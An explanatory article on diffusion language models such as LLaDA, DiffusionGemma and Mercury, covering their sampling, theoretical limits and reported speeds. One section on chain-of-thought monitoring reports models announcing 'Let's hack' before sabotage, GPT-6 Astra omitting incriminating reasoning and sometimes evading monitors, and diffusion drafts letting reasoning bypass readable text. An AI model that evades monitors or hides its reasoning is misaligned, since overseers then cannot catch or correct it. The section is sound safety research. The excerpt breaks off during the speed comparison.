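# Diffusion language models: how fast they are, and whether their intermediate drafts can be read

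## How diffusion language models write, and why readable reasoning matters

A diffusion language model writes by refining many positions of a text at the same time. It starts with a stretch of blank or random tokens (words or pieces of words) and goes over the whole stretch several times until the text is finished. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token per run of the network, and never change a token after writing it. Diffusion came to text from image generation, where a network learns to turn noise into a picture step by step. The main argument for using it on text is speed.

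Four models recur in the literature. Mercury, from Inception Labs, is proprietary, and outsiders can use it only through an API. Gemini Diffusion is also closed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* page describes it as an experimental demo that generates whole blocks of tokens at once and corrects errors as it goes.

LLaDA is an open research model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch and found that it performed about as well as LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta, on 15 standard benchmarks. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the family up to 100 billion parameters. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a new 8-billion-parameter version on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many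 as the original.

Google DeepMind released the fourth model, DiffusionGemma, with open weights in 2026. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers retrained Gemma 4 26B A4B, a finished autoregressive model, to do diffusion, using less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. DiffusionGemma can write out its reasoning before it answers, and anyone can inspect what happens between its passes.

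### One token at a time

An autoregressive model treats the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

To write each token, the model makes one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

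In an autoregressive model, each position draws on the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Every token has a key, which later positions use to calculate how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, a new token never changes the keys and values of the old ones. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in what is called the KV cache, so it processes each position only once. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each new token, which adds up to about half a million token positions for a 1,000-token answer.

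The cache saves arithmetic but doesn't reduce the number of passes, and each pass has to read the model's weights and the cache from memory. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, a machine serving a single user spends far more time moving this data than calculating, so the processor is mostly idle. Diffusion is an attempt to use that idle capacity by working on many tokens each time the weights are read.

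### A sentence in four passes

Suppose someone asks LLaDA why the ferry has not left, and the reply has eight positions. All eight start out masked, or blank. In each denoising step, the model makes one forward pass and predicts a token for every blank. The sampler, the procedure that turns predictions into text, then keeps the two predictions with the highest probability and masks the others again.

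| Step | Prediction | Draft after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry is because of tide was late | □ ferry □ because □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | The ferry stays because the water is low | The ferry □ because the □ □ □ |
| 3 | The ferry stays because the tide is high | The ferry □ because the tide is □ |
| 4 | The ferry waits because the tide is low | The ferry waits because the tide is low |

In step 1 the model has only the question as context. "Ferry" is a safe prediction because the question mentions it, and "because" is safe because the question asks why. The rest is muddled, since "because of tide was late" splices a sentence with "because of the tide" and one with "because the tide was late". This happens because the model predicts all the positions in a pass separately, so the word it picks for one position can't depend on the word it picks for a neighbouring position in the same pass. Masking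 the doubtful words again lets the model predict them a second time, now with "ferry" and "because" in place around them.

Step 2 produces a good sentence, but the sampler discards half of it because it can keep only its quota of two words. In step 3 the model predicts "high", which would have made the explanation wrong, but with too little confidence for the sampler to keep it. By step 4 the sampler has nothing left to mask. The finished reply doesn't show that "water" or "high" was ever a candidate. In LLaDA, even the next step doesn't receive those words, because the sampler replaces them with blanks.

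Nie and colleagues describe the process with a time *t* that runs from 1, when every position is masked, down to 0. When *t* falls to a smaller value *s*, the sampler re-masks a fraction *s*/*t* of the new predictions. With eight positions and four equal steps, it re-masks six positions after the first step, then four, then two, then none.

 

Here *s* is the clock's next, smaller reading. In theory, the predictions to mask should be chosen at random, but the LLaDA team found that masking the least confident ones works well. The number of steps is adjustable. With one step, the reply would be the muddled text in the first row. With eight, the model would fix one token per pass and so save no passes.

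Training runs the same process backwards. The developers take real text, draw a random *t*, mask each token with probability *t*, and train the network to fill in the blanks. The quantity it minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_0$ is the original text, $x_t$ the masked copy, and M the mask. Only masked positions count, and the factor 1/*t* compensates for the larger number of blanks in heavily masked copies. Older fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT masked a fixed share of each text. Varying the share from nothing to everything is what makes LLaDA able to write a text from a blank page, and it also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts real text.

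The drawback is that LLaDA processes the full sequence again at each step, as *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains. Every position draws on the positions to its right as well as to its left, so a new word at position six changes the keys and values at position one. A KV cache, which stores those keys and values, would be out of date after every step, so LLaDA does without one.

### Blank starts and random starts

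LLaDA and another open model, Dream, use masked diffusion, in which positions start blank. Once their standard samplers commit a token, later steps build on it and cannot change it. If "because" had been a mistake in step 1, the model would have had to fit the rest of the sentence to it.

DiffusionGemma uses uniform diffusion. Its canvas, the stretch of positions it refines together, is 256 tokens long and starts as tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. An eight-token canvas might begin as "Tuesday glass of ran violin seven under blue". Noise tokens aren't marked, so the network has to infer from context which tokens belong. The benefit is that any token can change into any other at any step. A "because" that the sampler accepted early can become "while" three steps later, and no token is final until the whole canvas is.

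The sampler's rule for what to keep rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are at a position. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain of one token. At each step, as the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* sets out, the procedure goes like this:

1. The model computes probabilities for all 256 positions, including those whose tokens it accepted before, and the sampler draws a token for each.
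2. The sampler ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts tokens in that order for as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to no more than 0.1.
3. It replaces every other token with a fresh random one.
4. It stops when the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the step before. Otherwise it goes on, up to 48 steps.

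The sampler can accept many more positions in a step when the model gives nearly all the probability at each position to one token. If entropy is measured in nats, a position where the model gives 99% to one token and 1% to another has an entropy of about 0.056, and the sampler can accept two such positions in a step. If the top token gets 99.99% instead, it can accept nearly a hundred. In the developers' tests, a canvas took about 12 steps on average, fewer for code and more for ordinary prose.

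DiffusionGemma also differs from LLaDA in that each step passes on a self-conditioning vector for every position, along with the draft. These vectors carry the model's token probabilities into the next step, so a word like "water" can drop out of the draft and still influence that step. The draft and the vectors together make up the model's intermediate state.

### Long answers, one canvas after another

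A canvas has a fixed length, and many answers are longer. The usual solution is block diffusion, which *Block Diffusion* (2025) presents as a cross between the two designs: autoregressive from block to block, with diffusion inside each block. If $x^b$ is block number *b*, the model satisfies

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \log p_\theta(x^b \mid x^{<b})$$

which is the autoregressive formula again with blocks where the tokens used to be. It also brings back the KV cache. Finished blocks no longer change, and they do not draw on later ones, so the model can store their keys and values. The drawback, which *Set Diffusion* (2026) tries to remove, is rigidity. The model has to finish each block before it starts the next, and it can update the cache only at those points.

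DiffusionGemma works this way. When a canvas is finished, the model makes one extra pass over it to add its keys and values to the cache, freezes the canvas, and fills a new one with random tokens. A reasoning trace of 2,048 tokens takes eight canvases. At 12 steps per canvas, that is roughly a hundred forward passes, where an autoregressive model would need about two thousand, though each diffusion pass involves much more arithmetic.

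The model's reasoning is easier to follow between canvases than within them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the finished tokens from one canvas join the prompt for the next, and the self-conditioning vectors reset to zero. Anything the model works out in canvas three and needs in canvas four must therefore pass through finished text. This restriction doesn't apply within a canvas.

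### Why researchers want to read the reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers train current reasoning models to write long chains of thought because doing so makes the models better at hard problems. Safety researchers can also inspect this reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious interactions, which the operator can then block or review. The monitor is usually another language model.

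This works surprisingly well because misbehaving models often state their intentions openly. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. This is partly because developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and mostly don't reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so the model has less reason to make it look innocent. OpenAI, which has built tests for this, says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

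Korbak and colleagues also give a structural reason to expect useful written reasoning. Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers of the network to later ones. An early layer can build on a late layer's result only if the model writes that result as a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. The text serves as the model's working memory, and people can normally follow it because the model learned to write from human language.

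That argument implies only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be elsewhere. It also doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought. On easy tasks, the written reasoning may justify the answer after the fact without having helped to produce it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read the computation well enough to compare it with the text.

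They measured two more modest properties instead: legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer). Five reasoning models scored above 97% on legibility and above 95% on coverage, on difficult problems that they had solved. These scores are good, but the models had no reason to hide anything. Monitorability is a separate property, defined as how well a monitor can infer properties of a model's behaviour from what it can read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways it can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, the text may contain it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may read a clear statement and still draw the wrong conclusion.

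The omissions became a more pressing problem in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade the company's monitors. Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, and the company found no sign of hidden codes in the text. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models and some architecture changes let a model do more without any written reasoning. They expect monitoring to get harder as models scale.

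The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, came to a similar view on 2 December. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with an estimated limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. When a model can solve a problem this way, the structural argument no longer guarantees that a monitor will have any reasoning to read.

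Diffusion also challenges this argument. In DiffusionGemma, the output of each denoising step goes back into the bottom of the network, up to 48 times, before any of the canvas is final. This gives the model a second route from late layers to early ones that doesn't pass through finished text. Engels and colleagues point out that the model can therefore keep several candidates for a word at once, revise a word, or let a later part of the canvas determine an earlier part, and the finished reasoning need not mention any of it. If a monitor can read the intermediate drafts, it may have more to work with for oversight than an autoregressive model offers. If it can't, a chain of thought from a diffusion model comes with weaker assurances than the same words from an autoregressive one. The two questions about these models are therefore how much speed they gain when the reasoning has to be equally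 good, and how much a person or a monitor can read while the text is still forming.

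## What theory says about the speed gain and its limits

The speed of a diffusion language model relative to an autoregressive one depends on how many finished tokens each forward pass produces and how much longer each pass takes. Hardware largely determines how long a pass takes. The number of tokens per pass depends on the text, because words that constrain one another are hard to generate at the same time.

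### Why a single user leaves the processor idle

When an autoregressive model serves one user, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, because for each token it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, analyse this with a quantity called arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a workload performs for each byte it moves. Every processor has a ridge point, which is its peak arithmetic speed $P_{\max}$ divided by its peak memory bandwidth $B_{\text{mem}}$. The roofline rule then gives the speed $P$ that a workload of intensity $I$ can reach:

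$$P = \min(P_{\max},\; B_{\text{mem}} \times I)$$

The workload is memory-bound (limited by data transfer) below the ridge point and compute-bound (limited by arithmetic) above it.

Take a processor that can do 300 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second, which puts its ridge point at 150 operations per byte. If each weight takes up two bytes, writing one token involves about one operation per byte, and the processor runs at 1/150 of its peak. Now let the model apply each weight to 256 positions before reading the next. The intensity rises to 256, the work becomes compute-bound, and the pass takes about 1.7 times as long as a single-token pass, even though it does 256 times the arithmetic. (This leaves out attention and the cache, which make the real ratio worse.)

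An autoregressive model can also use the idle time by serving many users at once and applying each weight to all their requests. The argument for diffusion is therefore strongest when a machine serves one user or a few, and it weakens as the batch size grows.

Keeping the processor busy doesn't guarantee faster generation, either. Peng and colleagues write throughput as operations per second divided by operations per token, and diffusion raises both. If a block diffusion model commits only one token per pass, then for a block of n positions it does about n times as much arithmetic per token as an autoregressive model. This extra work adds little time below the ridge point, but above it, each extra operation makes generation slower.

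### The speed-up formula

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* reduces the comparison to one line:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{TPF}}{r}$$

TPF, or tokens per forward pass, is the number of finished tokens divided by the number of passes used to produce them. The ratio $r$ is the time a diffusion pass takes divided by the time an autoregressive pass takes.

On a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, with one request at a time, a DiffusionGemma pass takes 13.56 milliseconds on average. Over seven benchmarks the model finished an average of 19.74 tokens per pass. That gives

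$$\frac{19.74}{0.01356\ \text{s}} \approx 1{,}456 \text{ tokens per second}$$

The original Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second on the same hardware, so the speed-up is 7.1-fold. The developers calculated the figure of 1,456 tokens per second from the time per pass on one workload (prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 1,024) and the number of tokens per pass on others.

The developers also state that a DiffusionGemma step takes only 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 step. Putting 3.2 into the formula gives a speed-up of 6.2, which doesn't match because the 3.2 covers only GPU computing time. Each model needs roughly another millisecond per pass for other work, such as turning token numbers back into text, which is a larger share of Gemma 4's shorter pass. At 204 tokens per second, Gemma 4 takes 4.9 milliseconds per token with this work included, so the end-to-end ratio is about 2.8.

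Much of the slowdown comes from Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only 8 of 128 specialised sub-networks (experts) per layer, plus one that all tokens share. The 256 tokens of a canvas together use about 84 different experts, and the processor has to read the weights of every one. This part of the pass takes 4.3 times as long as in Gemma 4, and attention takes about four times as long. Sampling goes from 0.56 to 3.06 milliseconds because the model has to compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary for 256 positions instead of one.

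With $r$ at 2.8, DiffusionGemma has to finish 2.8 tokens per pass to match Gemma 4's speed. Speculative decoding, in which a fast drafter proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, raises Gemma 4's speed to 303 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma then needs about 4.1 tokens per pass to keep up.

These thresholds show how much the speed gain depends on stopping early. If the sampler always took all 48 steps it is allowed per canvas, DiffusionGemma would generate about 5.3 tokens per pass (256 tokens in 48 passes), or 390 tokens per second, ignoring the extra pass that stores each finished canvas. It would be 1.9 times as fast as plain Gemma 4 and only 1.3 times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding. The rest of the gain comes from adaptive stopping, which ends work on a typical canvas after about 12 steps.

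The sampler can stop that early because the developers trained the model to be more certain of its predictions. After the first stage of training, the model finalized about 5 tokens per pass. The second stage combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which teaches a model to produce the same output in fewer steps. This lowered the entropy of the predictions, so the stopping rule took effect sooner and the rate rose to nearly 20 tokens per pass.

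However, a model can be certain and still be wrong. When the developers ran the model from the first stage with the 48-step limit, it often began with sound reasoning and then started repeating the same tokens. Repetitive text is very predictable, so the entropy dropped sharply and the sampler stopped early, resulting in low step counts but poor answers.

### Two good words, one bad pair

Choosing every word in a step separately is what muddled the first draft of the ferry sentence. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, illustrate the problem with city names. Suppose two blanks should read either "New York" or "Mexico City", with equal probability. A perfect model gives "New" and "Mexico" 50% each at the first position, and "York" and "City" 50% each at the second. If the sampler fills both blanks in the same step, this is what comes out:

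| Pair | Correct probability | Probability when drawn in one step |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% |
| Mexico City | 50% | 25% |
| New City | 0% | 25% |
| Mexico York | 0% | 25% |

More training wouldn't help, because every probability the model gave was already right. What went missing is the link between the two words. The measure of this loss is the total correlation,

$$C(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(y_i) - H(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

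where $H$ is entropy. It compares the uncertainty of the words taken one by one with their uncertainty taken together. Here each word carries one bit of uncertainty and the pair also carries only one, so $C = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. Kang and colleagues proved that even an ideal model has at least this much error when it writes the words in one step. If it takes several steps, the minimum error is the sum of the losses from each step, given the words already in place. With one token per step it is zero.

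Always taking the most likely token doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, if a model is asked to replace one randomly chosen item in a list of five with F, each position has a 4/5 probability of keeping its old item. A sampler that fills all five positions at once with their most likely tokens therefore returns the list unchanged.

Shuffling a list is trivial for a person but even harder to write in parallel. An ideal model that writes a random ordering of ten items two at a time gets a valid ordering only about 25% of the time, because the two items it draws together may be the same. The chance is below 0.04% if it writes all ten in one step, and 100% if it writes them one at a time. Copying a list has a total correlation of zero because the input fixes every item, so an ideal model can do it in one step at any length. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of LLaDA on the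 replacement and shuffling tasks and found that its accuracy followed these predictions.

### How the entropy-bounded sampler limits the damage

A sampler can't compute the total correlation directly, because the model gives it only separate probabilities for each position. Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, use an upper limit instead. A group of words taken together is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain member, so for any group $S$

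$$C(S) \le \sum_{i \in S} H_i - \max_{i \in S} H_i$$

Their sampler ranks the positions, for example by entropy, and accepts as many as it can while keeping the right-hand side below a chosen budget. DiffusionGemma's limit of 0.1 comes from this rule. Its sampler accepts positions in order of rising entropy, so the sum of entropies over the tokens already accepted equals the total minus the largest.

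In the city example, each blank has an entropy of one bit, or 0.69 nats (the natural-log unit the sampler uses). Accepting both would put the right-hand side at 0.69, far over the budget, so the sampler accepts only one. If it accepts "New", the model gives "York" a probability close to 1 in the next step, so getting a correct pair takes one extra pass.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues divide a sampler's error into model error, which comes from wrong probabilities, and dependence error, which comes from drawing tokens separately. The budget guarantees a limit only on the dependence error, and only as far as the model's probabilities are accurate. Their analysis also assumes masked diffusion in which accepted tokens stay fixed, whereas DiffusionGemma can revise them.

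DiffusionGemma also departs from the analysis by sharpening its probabilities before measuring their entropy, using a temperature that starts at 0.8 and falls with each step. At 0.8, a 90–10 split between two words becomes roughly 94–6, and the entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.23 nats. Because the budget of 0.1 applies to these sharpened probabilities, it is better understood as a setting that works well than as a proven limit on error.

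The rule can also be too cautious. If two blanks are each split between two words, their entropies are the same whether the words have to match or are independent, so the sampler is equally cautious in both cases. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) estimated the total correlation for sets of positions in four masked diffusion models. On three of them, the best predictor that used only the separate probabilities was off by about one bit. An entropy-bounded sampler therefore takes some unnecessary steps, but it cannot identify which ones they are.

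On LLaDA and Dream as released, the entropy-bounded sampler cut the number of passes by a factor of two to three on coding and mathematics benchmarks without lowering the scores. In one coding test with a budget of 0.1, Dream needed about 21 passes for answers of about 50 tokens, or 2.4 tokens per pass. With the same budget, DiffusionGemma produces roughly eight times as many, or about 20 tokens per pass. The models and tasks differ too much for the exact ratio to be meaningful, but the sampler alone clearly doesn't account for DiffusionGemma's rate. Much of the difference probably comes from the training that made DiffusionGemma's predictions more certain.

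### How the number of steps grows with length

If a text is twice as long, does it need twice as many steps? Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, proved that the answer depends on what counts as an error. They used two measures. Token error is perplexity, which reflects how improbable the text is per token, on average. Sequence error is the probability that a text contains any mistake at all:

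$$\text{SER}(p) = 1 - \sum_{x \in \mathcal{L}} p(x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all valid texts and $p(x)$ the probability that the model writes $x$. The two can come apart badly. If each token is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a text reads very well, but only 37% of 1,000-token texts are free of mistakes. For an essay that hardly matters. In a proof or a calculation, one wrong token can spoil everything after it.

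The theory is favorable for token error. Feng and colleagues studied n-gram languages, in which each word depends only on the *n* − 1 words before it. They proved that a masked diffusion model can come within a chosen distance of the best possible perplexity in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the length of the text. That number is on the order of $(n-1)/\varepsilon^n$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the permitted gap, so it can still be large.

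For sequence error, the result is negative. Feng and colleagues constructed a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a word from each, with a vocabulary of 16 words. To generate its texts with low sequence error, a diffusion model needs a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to their length. Below a certain fixed ratio of steps to tokens, more than half of the texts contain an error, even if the diffusion model's prediction for each single token is very close to the truth.

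Their experiments on artificial languages showed the same split. On texts of up to 512 tokens, the diffusion model matched the perplexity of an autoregressive model with about 64 steps. It still made some sequence errors at 2,048 steps, while the autoregressive model made none.

It is less clear how far this applies to DiffusionGemma. The negative theorem proves that one difficult language exists, but ordinary reasoning may or may not resemble it. The theorem also assumes a sampler that picks positions at random and never revises a token. Feng and colleagues leave uniform diffusion, the type DiffusionGemma uses, to future work.

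Growth in proportion to length doesn't rule out a speed-up. DiffusionGemma's steps grow that way, since each additional canvas of 256 tokens takes about 12 more. It is faster because each step covers about 20 tokens. The theorem doesn't identify the number of tokens per step at which errors dominate in real text, so it doesn't show whether 12 steps per canvas are too few.

Later work replaced the random sampler with ones closer to those in use. Cai and Li (2026), in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering*, studied a sampler that goes through the blanks in random order and stops each step when it has used up an entropy budget. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the expected number of steps is at most on the order of

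$$\frac{H(X_0)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $H(X_0)$ is the entropy of the whole text and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. This guarantees a saving when the text is predictable for its length. It fits what happened in DiffusionGemma's training, where lower entropy brought fewer steps. It also suggests a price, because a model with less entropy has fewer different answers to give. That's harmless for a sum, but less so for a story.

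The choice of which positions to fill together also matters. In *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling*, Wen, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest average number of steps that any deterministic rule could achieve, assuming perfect probabilities. For chains in which each symbol influences its neighbours and the influence fades with distance, this number grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the length. For 65,536 symbols, that is 4 plus a constant. The best rule first fills widely spaced positions, which are nearly independent, and then keeps halving the gaps. For random orderings of a list, no rule does much better than filling one item at a time. Even with half a bit of permitted error, a long list needs about three steps for every four items.

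Wen and colleagues also found that filling the most confident positions first can waste nearly all of the available parallelism. On those chains, a confidence-based rule that breaks ties from the left needs a number of steps proportional to the length. Real text is more varied, but on two pretrained models, Wen and colleagues' spaced-out schedule gave held-out text a higher probability in five steps than random selection did in eight.

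These results are for masked diffusion. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, extended the theory to uniform diffusion. They proved that the number of steps need grow only with the dual total correlation,

$$\text{DTC}(X) = H(X) - \sum_{i} H(X_i \mid X_{-i})$$

where $X_{-i}$ means every token except number *i*. This is the uncertainty of a text that remains after subtracting what is still uncertain about each token when all the others are known. If one coin flip determined every word of a text, it would be one bit however long the text was, since a single decision settles the rest.

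Chen and Wang also constructed a family of distributions over sequences of length *d* for which uniform diffusion needs about $\sqrt{d}$ passes, while masked diffusion can need about *d*. Uniform diffusion needs fewer passes here because the model's predictions are useful over a wider range of noise levels, which a sampler can find more quickly, and not because it can correct its mistakes, which would be the usual explanation. The proof uses a sampler designed to search for that range. DiffusionGemma's sampler doesn't do this, so the result shows what uniform diffusion can achieve in principle.

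### Reasoning whose steps depend on one another

Total correlation measures the error that comes from predicting tokens in parallel when several texts are acceptable. When a problem has only one correct solution and one way to write it, the question determines every token, so the total correlation is zero and a perfect predictor could fill the canvas in a single pass. A network still needs several passes for a long solution, because it can do only a limited amount of computation in each one.

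Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, start from this limit and object to how earlier theorems dealt with it. Those theorems typically assume that the sampler unmasks positions at random and that the model predicts well regardless of which positions are already filled in. But a random sampler might unmask the final answer first, and a model that predicts it correctly then has solved the problem in one pass, without intermediate steps. Svete and Sabharwal proved that the two assumptions together restrict a model to problems that a single pass can solve, which excludes most problems for which people use a chain of thought.

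They replace the random sampler with a planner that chooses which positions to fill or rewrite. A predictor then fills them. Both are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with limited numerical precision. What such a system can solve depends on how the number of steps grows with the size *N* of the problem, provided it has enough room to write down intermediate results:

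| Denoising steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | No more than a single transformer pass can solve |
| About log *N* | Includes every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading the input once |
| A fixed power of log *N* | All problems that parallel computers can solve efficiently (the class NC) |
| A fixed power of *N* | All problems that a chain of thought of comparable length can solve |

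One problem in the second row is tracking a ball under five cups while someone swaps them. A chain of thought follows the swaps one by one, so 1,024 swaps take 1,024 steps. A diffusion model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at once, and then combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the list, so ten rounds are enough.

Other problems don't break up like this, such as finding the output of a logic circuit that is given as part of the question, or linear programming (maximising a quantity under linear constraints). Most theorists doubt that every problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently also has an efficient parallel solution. If they are right, no diffusion model can solve these problems in general when the number of steps is limited to a fixed power of log *N*. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that autoregressive models are the better choice for such problems, partly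 because they can use a KV cache.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out reducing thousands of steps to a few dozen as problems grow, but it allows a constant sevenfold reduction. Block diffusion also recovers much of the cache's benefit.

*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) reaches a matching result by describing computations as circuits. A diffusion model with room for a chain of thought needs as many steps as the circuit has layers. The steps in the known construction for an autoregressive model grow with the total number of components in the circuit.

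Jiang and colleagues also proved that a model can do more if it can change tokens it has already written. One example is producing a random string of A's and B's with an even number of B's. A model that can revise could write a random string and then, treating the string as a ring, replace each letter with B if it differs from the next letter and with A if it doesn't. Going around a ring, the letter changes an even number of times, so the number of B's is always even. A model that can't revise and has no scratch space can't produce these strings in a fixed number of steps.

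Both papers prove that suitable networks exist, but training might not find them. Svete and Sabharwal expect the planning in their constructions to be hard for transformers to learn.

The number of steps needed for written reasoning therefore depends on how many stages must happen in sequence, which can be much smaller than the number of tokens. Suppose a ferry makes six trips with 48 passengers each and three with 20, and each ticket costs 5 euros. To find the total ticket sales, a model can work out 288 and 60 in the same step, add them to get 348 in the next, and multiply by the price in a third. The full explanation might run to 60 tokens, but a dozen steps are plenty because most of those tokens are ordinary wording that the model can fill in alongside the numbers.

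Now suppose the problem is an account balance that changes 30 times, with a fee that depends on the balance after each change. Every line needs the result of the line before. The model can still generate the wording in parallel, but 12 steps are enough only if it works out several changes in one pass.

DiffusionGemma's step counts vary in the direction this predicts. It took about 9 steps per canvas on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and about 17 on Codeforces programming contests. Its speed was around 1,870 tokens per second on GSM8K and 950 on Codeforces. Longer chains of dependence may not cause the extra steps, because harder text may simply be less predictable.

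The model also takes extra steps only when it is uncertain. If it is confident of a wrong balance in line four, the sampler accepts the number, and the model can fill in later lines to match it. The model can still revise the number until it finishes the canvas, but if it doesn't, every later canvas builds on the wrong balance.

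## What developers report about speed

Most published speeds for diffusion language models come from the companies that build them. The headline figures since February 2025 range from about 700 to 1,500 tokens per second.

| Model | Released | Tokens per second | Hardware | Rivals chosen for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Mini | February 2025 | 1,109 | H100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (201), GPT-4o Mini (59) |
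| Mercury Coder Small | February 2025 | 737 | H100 | The same |
| Gemini Diffusion | May 2025 | 1,479 | Not disclosed | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
| Mercury (chat) | June 2025 | 708 | Not disclosed | GPT-4.1 Nano (96), Claude 3.5 Haiku (67) |
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | 1,009 | Nvidia Blackwell | Claude Haiku 4.5 (89), GPT-5 Mini (71) |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | Over 1,000 | One H100 | Gemma 4 |
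| Mercury 2.5 | September 2026 | 1,107 | Unnamed Nvidia GPUs | Mercury 2 |
| Mercury 3 | October 2026 | 1,068 | Unnamed Nvidia GPUs | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

Google DeepMind's speed figure for DiffusionGemma comes from a machine serving one user. The other models' developers haven't published how many users shared the hardware.

### The first figures, in 2025

Stefano Ermon, chief executive of Mercury's developer, Inception, claimed in *Introducing Mercury, the World's First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model* that Mercury runs at up to ten times the speed of the fastest mainstream models. The paper *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, timed Mercury Coder's answers to programming prompts from the first token to the last, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each.

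Inception ran the models on its own serving software, tuned for low latency. The rivals' speeds were medians across the cloud providers that offered each model. The test therefore shows the speed a customer would have got from each service in early 2025, but not how much of the difference came from diffusion rather than hardware, software or the number of other customers.

The reported speedup also depends on which model is used for comparison. Mercury Coder Mini was 19 times as fast as GPT-4o Mini but only 5.5 times as fast as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In *Introducing Mercury, our General Chat Diffusion Large Language Model*, Birnbaum claimed that the chat model was more than seven times as fast, which is true when it is compared with GPT-4.1 Nano. The same table lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 329 tokens per second, and the chat model is only about twice as fast as that.

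The speed gap is smaller on short tasks. On Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code completions from different models, the average wait was 0.25 seconds for Mercury Coder Mini and 0.84 seconds for GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o Mini's wait was 3.4 times as long, although Mercury generates 19 times as many tokens per second. (The text of the paper puts Mercury's wait at 25 milliseconds, but 0.25 seconds fits the paper's claim that Mercury is about four times faster.) Completions are short, so network delays and processing the prompt probably account for much of the wait.

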